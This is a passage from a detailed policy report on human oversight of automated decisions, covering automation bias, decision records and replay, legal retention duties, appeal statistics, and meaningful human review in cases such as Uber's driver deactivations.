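*Judging first* means that the professional records an answer before seeing the prediction. The ear-disease study used this order but had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore helps people keep their own opinion but does not improve it. It takes longer, and it suits tasks that professionals already do well, such as experts reading mammograms, better than the ultrasound task, where the clinicians needed the model's help.

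A more promising approach is to show evidence that people can check quickly. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes designs that get users to consider the evidence for themselves from designs that help them understand the AI and its reliability. Feature attributions are the second kind. In the lender's case, it would help the officer more to see the name, address and account number on the credit bureau's entry for the late payment next to the applicant's own details. The officer could spot another person's address in seconds, without knowing anything about the model.

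In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people solved mazes with an AI's suggested exits. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer to a hard maze much easier to check, but not when checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze. Anyone can verify the correct exit from a maze, but a doctor estimating a patient's risk over the next year has no such conclusive check, and no explanation can supply one.

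The software can also flag cases in which it is likely to be wrong. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* recommends that models report their uncertainty and pass ambiguous cases to an expert. The thyroid review recommends that software reject images that are too poor to use. Either measure would direct attention to a small number of cases, which is more realistic than asking staff to be equally suspicious of all of them. But a model can only flag problems that show up in its data. A model with no record of thalassaemia might not flag the case of the vegan who had the condition, whose prediction of fatigue was plausible but wrong. Flags could also make staff less careful with unflagged cases. A specific flag, such as "only one of two credit bureaus reports this late payment", helps because the officer then knows what to look up.

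Warnings are easier to provide but less dependable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias, in an experiment where 175 university students classified invented tissue samples. But the clinicians who followed bad advice on chest X-rays had also received a warning. The AI Act's provision on staying aware of automation bias will probably achieve little if developers and deployers rely on training slides to meet it.

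More detail doesn't reliably help either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested giving participants separate advice for each kind of data instead of one combined recommendation, and they became worse at overriding wrong advice. Afroogh and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 explanation systems in which interactive ones contributed most to users' understanding but were the least used. With an interactive system, the loan officer could remove the late payment and see the score rise from 52 to 60, which would at least show that this one entry decides the case and is worth verifying.

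Results vary so much between tasks and people that an organisation needs to measure how its own staff use a system. The thyroid review advises recording the professional's initial judgement, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both the correct answers that became wrong and the errors that staff corrected. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a diagnostic assistant on simulated patients for both accuracy and overreliance before any clinic used it. The invented lender could similarly mix fictitious files with known errors, such as a stranger's late payment, into its officers' ordinary work. If the officers catch two out of twenty errors, the lender shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

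## Keeping records from which one decision can be reconstructed

Suppose the loan officer refuses the applicant with 42 points in March, and the applicant asks for an explanation in September. By then the credit bureau has deleted the late payment, and the lender has a new version of its model that takes off 11 points for high debts instead of 10. If the lender runs the current model on the current file, it gets 70 − 5 − 11 − 5 = 49. An explanation based on that run would name high debts and low income but not the late payment, because it would describe the September calculation rather than the one used for the refusal.

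This can happen without dishonesty, because attribution software explains whichever model and data someone gives it. To explain the March decision, the lender needs a *decision record* that it made in March.

### What the record has to hold

| What the lender keeps | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The input values as they stood | The lender explains a file that has since changed |
| The source and date of each value | The applicant doesn't know which bureau to contact, or whether an entry was out of date |
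| The code that turns inputs into features | The same debts may count as high under one version and not under another |
| The model version | A later version may give a different score |
| The threshold and any business rules | Nobody can tell whether 57 points meant refusal (with a threshold of 60) or approval (with 55) |
| The output | There is nothing to compare a repeat calculation with |
| The explanation sent, with its method and reference | The lender can later defend the refusal with different reasons |
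| What staff saw and did, and when | Nobody can tell whether the officer judged the file or just confirmed the 42 |

Organisations most easily neglect records of human oversight. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence of this oversight. Better evidence would identify the reviewer and show their authority, what would make them step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

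*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a standard for the record as a whole. The record must be true, and someone who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to explain the outcome, tell what the outcome can be relied on for, work it out again and challenge it. If the decision involved judgement that nobody can repeat, the record should include that fact. Brandes developed the standard for decisions about things such as images and dataset entries, but it suits a loan refusal well.

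The record also has to be made at the time of the decision. An officer who writes down their reasons afterwards may remember them accurately, but a reader can't distinguish an accurate memory from a later justification. US courts apply a similar rule to government agencies. As Brandes recounts, the Supreme Court held in 2020 that an agency may elaborate on the reasons it originally gave but may not add new ones.

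Software can check whether a record is complete, but not whether it is true or useful. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 versions with one defect each. A standard format check caught every version that lacked a required field and none of the others. It accepted a record in which the rule, the limits and the way to challenge the decision were blank. Stricter checks can catch more, but a false record still passes if every field is filled in.

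### Replaying the decision

The best test of a record is to use it to repeat the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of replay, which uses the recorded inputs, from asking a model afterwards to give its reasons. For the invented lender, a replay has five steps:

1. Load the inputs stored in March, not the current credit file.
2. Run the March feature code and check that it finds low income, high debts and a late payment.
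3. Run the March version of the model and check that the score is 42.
4. Apply the March threshold and business rules, and check that the result is a refusal.
5. Recalculate the explanation with the stored method and reference, and compare it with the letter.

If the score isn't 42, the number itself may suggest what went wrong:

| Replayed score | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 41 | Someone ran the newer model, which takes off 11 points for high debts |
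| 50 | The software used the current credit file, which no longer has the late payment |
| 57 | Newer feature code has a higher cut-off for debts and no longer counts this applicant's as high |
| 49 | The software used both the newer model and the current file |

A score of 50 could also mean that newer code ignores payments less than 60 days late, so the lender needs to compare the results of each step as well as the final score. If the lender has used the right inputs, code and version and still doesn't get 42, the record is wrong somewhere, and the lender shouldn't rely on it to defend the refusal.

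A score of 42 shows that the record and the software agree, but not that the late payment was the applicant's. To check whose payment it was, someone has to trace the recorded source back to the bureau.

### Reviewing more than the model

Even a perfect replay leaves out why the lender built this model, who chose the cut-off for high debts and whether officers were free to disagree with the score. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that organisations should make the whole process reviewable. They divide it into four stages with 12 steps:

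| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, defining the problem, assessing the impact |
| Model building | Collecting data, preparing them, training, testing |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure |

At each step, the organisation works out who may later have to account for what, and to whom, and keeps the records needed to do so. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will use them. For example, a regulator might want the lender's tests on different groups of applicants, while the applicant needs the entry from the credit file.

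The framework draws on English administrative law, under which courts generally review how a public body reached a decision, not whether the outcome was right. They ask, for example, whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, or left the decision entirely to someone else. A court can answer many such questions without understanding the model, by examining the features its designers chose and the data that went in. Cobbe and colleagues think the same broad view of a decision would help in any sector, though they don't propose holding private companies to the legal standards for public bodies.

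They also insist on recording what happens, since daily practice often departs from written procedure. The invented lender's manual might require an officer to read every file before refusing an application. If a reviewer found in the logs that officers kept each file open for four seconds, the reviewer would have good reason to doubt that they were reading the files.

The framework's main weakness is that it lets the organisation decide which records are appropriate. Cobbe and colleagues say they don't prescribe how to build reviewable systems. A lender could therefore keep thorough records of its training data but very few of individual refusals. The framework works best with a fixed minimum set of records for each decision, such as the eight items above.

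### When the vendor changes the model

A lender can store every version of a scorecard it runs itself, but usually not of a model it rents over the internet, because the vendor may update or withdraw the model. The lender may not notice an update.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted language models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each model a one-letter prompt and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next pieces of text. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages and looked for shifts too large to be chance. They found 37 likely changes across 29 of the models. A change could come from the model, its standing instructions or the hardware, and the method doesn't show which.

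This kind of hourly check costs about 14 cents a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, so a deployer has little excuse not to run one where it can. But only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, provided the necessary probabilities. The check also only detects that a model has changed. To keep access to the old version, the deployer needs a vendor that promises to keep old versions available, or a model it can download and store itself.

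### When the same case gives different answers

Replaying a request to a language model can fail to reproduce the original output even if nothing has changed. Some variation comes from the random choice between continuations, and some from the way providers run their models. According to Chauvin and colleagues, other customers' requests in the same batch can slightly alter the calculation, and successive requests may go to different processors.

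In the earlier résumé example, a single replay would contradict a recorded rejection about three times in ten. The employer would need to run the case many times to check whether the recorded result was plausible. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that an auditor who gets a different answer can't tell whether chance, a new version or a changed input caused the difference, so the record must include the version and settings. The survey suggests that auditors replay a sample of decisions and report how often the results match and why any differ.

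A system can also reach the same decision through different steps. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a language model that could use software tools handled the same faulty trade record three times. It quarantined the record every time, but called a tool for escalating the case to a human only in the first run. An auditor who compared only the final decisions would have missed that difference.

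### Privacy, cost and staff

Decision records contain personal data, which organisations must not keep for longer than necessary under privacy law. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a leak could expose people and that police or surveillance agencies may take an interest in the records. Deleting everything early protects the applicant's privacy but destroys the evidence they would need to challenge the decision. A reasonable compromise is to restrict access, log each use of the records and delete them once the time for complaints and legal claims has passed.

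Storing the inputs to every decision can be cheap, which weakens cost as an objection to keeping them. The payment-fraud system described earlier scores about 4.2 million payments a day on 87 features. At eight bytes per value, the features would take up about 3 gigabytes a day, or roughly a terabyte a year. Recording every event in every system would cost far more, and Cobbe and colleagues note that it could also give reviewers too much material to work through. The harder expense is keeping old software working, since a model from three years ago may depend on programs that nobody maintains.

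Staff may also resist record-keeping. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Almost a quarter reported that employees had pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it, but 50 of the 58 who thought it had changed their organisation described the change as positive. Software recorded information automatically in 87% of respondents' organisations, and 47% kept some records by hand. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't test whether anyone could reconstruct a decision from the records.

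Resistance to faking matters most for the parts of a record that people write themselves. An officer who knows that a supervisor will check for written reasons can paste the same sentence into every file. Automatic timestamps and a log of the pages the officer opened are harder to fake, though they don't show what the officer was thinking.

### What the law requires organisations to keep

| Law | Who keeps the records | What they keep | How long |
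|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Lender | Information used to evaluate the application, the refusal notice and reasons, and any written allegation by the applicant that the lender broke the law | 25 months after notifying the applicant |
| Colorado's statute | Deployer | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance | 3 years after the decision |
| Colorado's statute | Developer | The same, including version identifiers, changelogs and update notices | 3 years after creating the record |
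| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Developer and deployer | Automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Developer | Technical and quality-management documents about the system | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into use |

The credit rule comes closest to requiring a record of each decision. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender must usually keep business credit records for 12 months, and if it knows it is under investigation, it must keep them until the matter is over. The rule doesn't mention model versions or feature code. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* also allows a lender that decides mechanically, using only items entered from a written application, to keep just what it entered. If a clerk typed the applicant's income wrongly, rerunning the decision would reproduce the error, and the written application that could reveal it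 might be gone.

The Colorado statute allows more time but is vaguer. The Colorado General Assembly wrote that a deployer's records "may include" version identifiers and changelogs, but didn't list inputs or scores. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would fill part of this gap, because organisations would need to keep inputs and scores to disclose them on request. Deployers would also have to repeat a decision with corrected data, though the draft doesn't specify whether to use the old model or the current one. After a human review, they would have to keep a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the evidence available and a written justification.

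The two Colorado periods can also end at different times. Suppose a developer documents a version in January 2027 and a lender uses it to refuse someone in December 2029. The lender must keep its records until December 2032, but the developer may discard its own from January 2030.

The AI Act has the shortest retention period for evidence about individual decisions. Its ten-year duty covers the documents about the system listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, not records of what happened to one applicant. The logs are more relevant, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires them for identifying risks and monitoring the system. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a credit model's log might comply without holding everything needed to replay a decision. The postponement to December 2027 and the exemption for many existing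 systems also apply to these duties.

Logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An employer that deleted its logs after six months couldn't use them to answer a candidate who asked about a decision in the seventh month. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other regulatory documents.

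### Who owes the explanation and who holds the evidence

The laws usually place the duty to explain on the deployer, but much of the evidence may belong to its suppliers. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article by Piernot and Ana Jankov, observes that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the instructions to the model, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds or any later processing of its answer.

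Sometimes no single company can assemble all of this. An employer might rent a hiring tool from one firm, which uses another firm's language model on a third firm's servers. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company in such a chain can add its own instructions to the model but see only those. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what a company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon".

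The retention duties don't close this gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor holds them all, the deployer has nothing to keep, and the article doesn't require it to obtain copies. Colorado's disclosure duty likewise covers only what the developer supplies. The August draft would require companies in the middle of a chain to collect the original developer's documentation and pass it on, but general documentation doesn't show what happened in one case.

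For now, deployers have to close the gap through contracts. A useful contract would require the vendor to send a version number with every output, announce updates in advance, keep old versions running for as long as people can challenge decisions, and rerun a case on request. Deployers have a strong reason to ask for these terms, because Colorado's draft would hold them responsible for explanations that only the vendor may be able to supply. A large bank can probably get them, but a small employer that rents a hiring tool for a few vacancies a year has little bargaining power. It should check what records the tool provides before using it to reject anyone.

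## Challenging a decision and having a person review it

The refusal letter to the applicant with 42 points gives three reasons: high debts, low income and a late payment. The applicant has never paid a bill late, but the credit bureau has put a stranger's missed payment in their file.

The lender's explanation can't reveal this mistake, because the −8 for the late payment faithfully describes what the model did. To find it, someone has to compare the bureau's entry with facts from outside the model, and the applicant is usually the first person who can.

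### Why correcting the error isn't enough

In the US, the applicant can order the report from the bureau named in the letter. Suppose they notice an address where they have never lived and dispute the entry. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Once it removes the late payment, the applicant asks the lender to decide again. The new score is 50, and the lender refuses again.

If the rest of the file is accurate, the right to correct data gives the applicant no further help. The Colorado General Assembly let people correct inaccurate personal data used in a decision, but excluded opinions, predictions and scores. European guidelines extend the right of correction to the score and let people add information to their file. Neither approach requires a lender to change its formula or threshold.

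Thornhill's comment on Colorado's draft rules, published by Contestability, separates correcting false data from questioning whether an organisation should have relied on a score or inference. The applicant now has to question the lender's reliance on the 50, and could do so in several ways:

| Argument, after the late payment is gone | Evidence | Score if the reviewer agrees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
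| My income figure is out of date, because I now work full time | Contract and payslips | 60 | approve |
| One of the debts is a joint loan that my former partner repays | Bank statements | 65 | approve |
| Taking off 5 extra points for having both problems is unjustified | The lender's data on repayment | 55 | refuse |

A reviewer with the right documents can settle the arguments about this applicant's income and debts in an afternoon. The argument about the interaction affects everyone with a low income and high debts. Waiving the 5 points for this applicant alone would treat them better than others in the same position who hadn't complained, and would still leave them 5 points short. The reviewer should pass this argument to whoever is responsible for the model, and the lender should tell the applicant the outcome.

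A reviewer might also approve the loan at 50 points because of something the model doesn't record, such as ten years of regular saving. To do this, the reviewer needs the power to override the score and the time to read the file.

### Whether people notice errors and object

According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, the Dutch data protection authority found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they can ask for a person to step in when software decides something about them.

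The best evidence on whether people can find errors in their own files comes from the US Federal Trade Commission's 2012 report to Congress on the accuracy of credit reports. In the study, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help, and about 26% found at least one error that could matter to a lender. After disputes, about 21% of all participants got a correction, 13% saw a score change, and 5% moved into a better risk category. Like the applicant whose score rises from 42 to 50, most people who got a correction didn't move into a better category. Unlike the study's participants, someone with only a refusal letter has to know that a report exists, order it and make sense of it alone.

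Experiments on automated decisions have mostly measured whether people think a process is fair. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues gave 267 participants an imaginary loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes, and participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Together, the studies suggest that people care more about having someone hear their case than about having someone supervise the system.

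Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested several styles of explanation for decisions such as loans and insurance prices. The style affected how just a decision seemed mainly when participants could compare styles. An applicant normally sees only one, so a single letter may not give them enough to judge the explanation by.

People also judge a process by its result. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Wang, Harper and Zhu found that participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. The outcome affected their ratings more than being told that the algorithm was biased against certain groups. An organisation that waits for complaints will therefore hear little about unfair rules from the people who benefit from them.

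*Some critical and ethical perspectives on the empirical turn of AI interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2022) reports a randomised study of how readily different explanations lead people to denounce a bad decision. It suggests that organisations free to choose their explanations tend to end up with ones that provoke little protest. For example, a lender that compared explanation letters by counting complaints could unintentionally settle on the least useful one. In the study, the effect of an explanation also varied with the recipient's gender and education.

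These fairness experiments are better evidence of what people want from a review than of how many wrong decisions reviews would catch. None of them put a false entry in someone's real file and tracked whether that person found it and pursued a complaint to the end.

### How many people appeal, and how many succeed

Appeal figures come from actual decisions, though they usually don't separate automated decisions from others. KFF, a US health-policy research group, found that insurers on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov refused about 19% of in-network claims in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those refusals, and the insurers upheld 56% of the ones appealed. KFF also found that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public programme for older people, refused 6.4% of requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed more often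 there, and usually won.

Online platforms in the EU must let users complain about a removed post or a suspended account. The European Commission has reported that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in roughly two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Platforms make billions of these decisions a year, so users contest only a small share.

| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that changed the decision |
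|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims, 2023 | under 1% | 44% |
| Medicare Advantage advance approvals, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7%, wholly or partly |
| EU platform moderation | a small share | about 30% |

Only 11.7% of Medicare Advantage refusals were appealed, and 81.7% of those appeals overturned the refusal. Appeals therefore overturned about 9.6% of all refusals, which doesn't show that four in five refusals are wrong, because nobody reviewed the other 88.3%. If reviewers had examined every refusal, they might have overturned anything from about 10% to 98%. The true figure must lie well inside that range, but appeal statistics alone aren't enough to determine it.

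The people who appeal aren't a random sample. Suppose a share *e* of refusals are wrong, a share *w* of the wrongly refused people contest, and a share *r* of the rightly refused people do. If reviewers never made mistakes, then:

share of appeals that succeed = *ew* / [*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*]

Suppose a large lender refuses 50,000 people, 2,500 of them wrongly, and 5,000 people contest. The lender's model and its reviewers are the same in every row of this table:

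| Who contests | Wrong refusals among the 5,000 | Success rate | Wrong refusals never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people are much more likely to contest | 1,000 | 20% | 1,500 |
| Everyone is equally likely to contest | 250 | 5% | 2,250 |
| Wrongly refused people are less likely to contest | 100 | 2% | 2,400 |

The last row could describe a lender whose letters are so vague that people with a false entry in their files don't realise it. Its low success rate would look like evidence of an accurate model. Better letters would raise the rate, and someone who saw only that rate might think the lender had got worse.

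A decision can be reversed even if it was right on the evidence available at the time. For example, a doctor may appeal with a document that was missing from the first request. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes with platforms, overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so cases, but some of these were default rulings made because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content.

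### When a review counts as real

European regulators have warned against token human reviews in their GDPR guidelines since 2017. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary of the draft, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds.

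The Dutch Data Protection Authority turned this test into practical advice. Its consultation draft of March 2025, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on academic research, court decisions and its staff's experience. The final guidance followed in July. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government page, it contains questions about people, technology, design, process and governance. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) adds that reviewers should consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. For the invented applicant, those would include the new employment contract and the former partner's repayments.

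Colorado's statute defines "meaningful human review", which people can request from January 2027 if they receive an unfavourable decision that a system materially influenced. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also be able to find out what the output is for, its main limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it, but the statute doesn't require access to the source code or model weights.

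"Primary evidence" is the most useful part of this definition. A printout showing 42 points and three contributions is evidence of what the software did, but establishing who missed the payment takes the bureau's entry and the applicant's identity documents. A reviewer who read only the printout, however carefully, would not have met the definition.

The organisation has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which weakens the right because the statute doesn't define the phrase. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, a half-hour review costs $25, which is trivial for a mortgage but may be more than a lender expects to earn from a small credit line. The fairest reading is that the phrase affects how thorough a review must be, so a small loan gets a shorter review rather than none. An organisation could still argue that it owes no review for a small loan, unless the attorney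 general's rules exclude that reading.

Thornhill would add protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. This matters far more to someone whose income has stopped than to a loan applicant, who would have no loan during the review either way.

### California's rule for dismissals

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must first direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use that output.

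The main problem is that the statute lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the data that produced it, as well as with personnel files, work products and interviews with witnesses. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing someone whose scanner was idle for 50 minutes, when in fact its battery had died. The reviewer would learn about the battery by asking the supervisor but not by opening the scanner log, yet either check could satisfy the wording. A June version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 947* bill analysis, would have required an "independent investigation", but the legislature dropped this requirement.

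Along with the decision, the employee must receive a notice that says the employer relied primarily on an automated system and a person corroborated the output, and that gives a contact for questions. The employee can then ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the system used. An earlier version would have given them a copy of the last 12 months of data, which would have made the idle scanner easier to find. The Act doesn't give the employee a right to have the decision reconsidered, so an employee who finds the mistake at this stage has to rely on the employer's goodwill, a regulator or some other law.

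Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the legislature removed a right for workers to sue. It kept a rule that once someone has shown that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the Act. This helps employees, who can't see how the decision was made.

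| | European guidance | Colorado | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person reviews | Before the decision, or on request afterwards | On request, after an unfavourable decision | Before discipline or dismissal |
| What they consider | All relevant data, including what the affected person adds | Relevant, available primary evidence | The system's own data or other supporting information |
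| Main limit | Covers decisions that are otherwise fully automated and have significant effects | "Commercially reasonable" | Covers only decisions that rely primarily on a system |

The final version of SB 947 also replaces "workers" with "employees", and the employer's main duties no longer cover account deactivation. The bill would therefore probably not cover app drivers who work as independent contractors, although drivers brought the cases that have done the most to show what a token review looks like.

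### The Uber drivers in the Amsterdam courts

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam and argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that its software only detected possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*, an account was closed only if two employees of Uber's risk team agreed. Uber's internal rules also required them to look at facts beyond the software's findings. In March 2021, the first court accepted that people had been involved in the decisions.

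The appeal court disagreed in April 2023 about three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber hadn't shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that brought the cases, quotes the court's further reasons that the employees worked remotely in Kraków and that Uber hadn't made their qualifications or level of knowledge clear. The court concluded that their involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

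The court found that Uber had described a procedure without showing what the reviewers did in these cases. It didn't find that two reviewers are always too few. If Uber had a record of the evidence the reviewers opened and the explanations they rejected, producing it might have changed the result.

The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview with that driver before closing the account, so the court considered human involvement plausible. It makes sense to look for an interview, because it gives the person a chance to supply facts the software doesn't have. But it shows only that a conversation took place, since the employee can still do what the software recommended regardless of what the person said.

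That driver's request for an explanation failed too, because the court read the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic as covering only fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading and notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. The criticism is strong because, on the court's reading, a company that adds a genuine reviewer can owe the affected person less information, even though that person still needs to know what output the software gave the reviewer. The newer EU laws on credit and platform work avoid this problem by also covering decisions that software only supports.

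For the other three drivers, Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level. The court accepted that trade secrets could justify withholding some details, but not everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a court ordered Uber that October to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

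### The €825 million fine

A separate case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands, and it fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026.

*Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority CNIL, summarises the Dutch authority's findings about Uber. Uber temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud, and deactivated others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions, made between 2018 and 2022, and that Uber hadn't properly told drivers about them. According to PPC Land, the authority accepts that Uber has since stopped the practice.

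Uber disputes the findings and the amount, and has appealed. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says its policies include human reviews and chances to dispute a suspension. It says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it didn't make them permanent without a human review. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and points out that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

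The disagreement over permanent deactivations is about facts, and the appeal may settle it. Uber's answer is weaker on temporary deactivations, because a driver who can't work for a week loses a week's income, and a later review doesn't give it back. The figure of 126 covers one reason for deactivation in one year, so it isn't the total number of drivers the case concerns, which the Dutch authority hasn't published.

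The amount of the fine depends mainly on the company's size. PPC Land calculates that it is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion, while the legal maximum is 4%. The final sum may be lower, since courts have annulled or are still considering close to 40% of the value of announced GDPR fines. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them, which the fine doesn't provide.

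### Whether reviewers just confirm the machine

The Amsterdam ruling illustrates a broader criticism of human review, which *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) traces through two ideas from 2019. Ben Wagner called the use of people as rubber stamps in an otherwise automated process "quasi-automation", and warned that it lets organisations avoid rules written for automated decisions. Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to a system takes the blame when it fails. Under SB 947, a reviewer could sign a dismissal based on a vendor's model and a threshold someone else chose.

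The essay's main example is an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore that dismissed about 300 of its roughly 2,500 full-time staff for inefficiency in just over a year. In a 2018 letter, a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. Both statements could be true, because supervisors may have had the power to override the system without using it. To judge what they contributed, one would need to know how many recommendations they rejected and why.

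Green (2022) goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that requiring it makes flawed systems appear safe. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. The experiments with professionals support his first claim, since even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

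One reply is that a reviewer on appeal has a different job from a radiologist with a stack of images. The appeal reviewer knows that someone disputes this particular decision, and often has new evidence. The 44% and 82% success rates for health insurance appeals show that reviewers don't always confirm the first answer, but not how often that answer came from software. In Allegheny County, child-protection staff were less likely to follow faulty scores when they had other information about the case. These examples give much more reason for confidence in reviewers who have independent evidence than in those who have only the score.

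A high confirmation rate also doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping. In the earlier example with a 20% success rate, a perfect reviewer would confirm 80% of the contested refusals. A lazy reviewer who granted one appeal in five at random would have nearly the same confirmation rate but would overturn few of the wrong refusals. An organisation can tell the two apart only by testing reviewers on cases with known correct answers, or by having a second person decide some appeals without seeing the first result.

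It also helps to show the reviewer the score last. The hypothetical lender could first give them the applicant's objection and documents, and have them write down whether the late payment, the income and the debts are correct. The reviewer should also not be the officer who signed the original refusal, because that officer would have to admit a mistake to reverse it.

### How much review an organisation can afford

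The time needed for careful review depends heavily on which decisions are reviewed. Suppose a lender makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, 5% of them are refusals, and a tenth of the people refused contest the decision. At 30 minutes each, reviewing the 5,000 contested decisions would take 2,500 hours, while reviewing all 1,000,000 would take 500,000 hours.

The next table uses the same assumptions as before: 2,500 of the 50,000 refusals are wrong, 1,000 of the wrongly refused people contest the decision, and reviewers recognise every mistake. It counts one employee as 1,600 hours of work a year.

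| What the lender reviews | Cases | Hours | Employees | Wrong refusals found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested refusals | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| A random sample of refusals | 1,000 | 500 | 0.3 | about 50 |
| Every refusal | 50,000 | 25,000 | 16 | 2,500 |
| Every decision | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 313 | 2,500, plus mistaken approvals |

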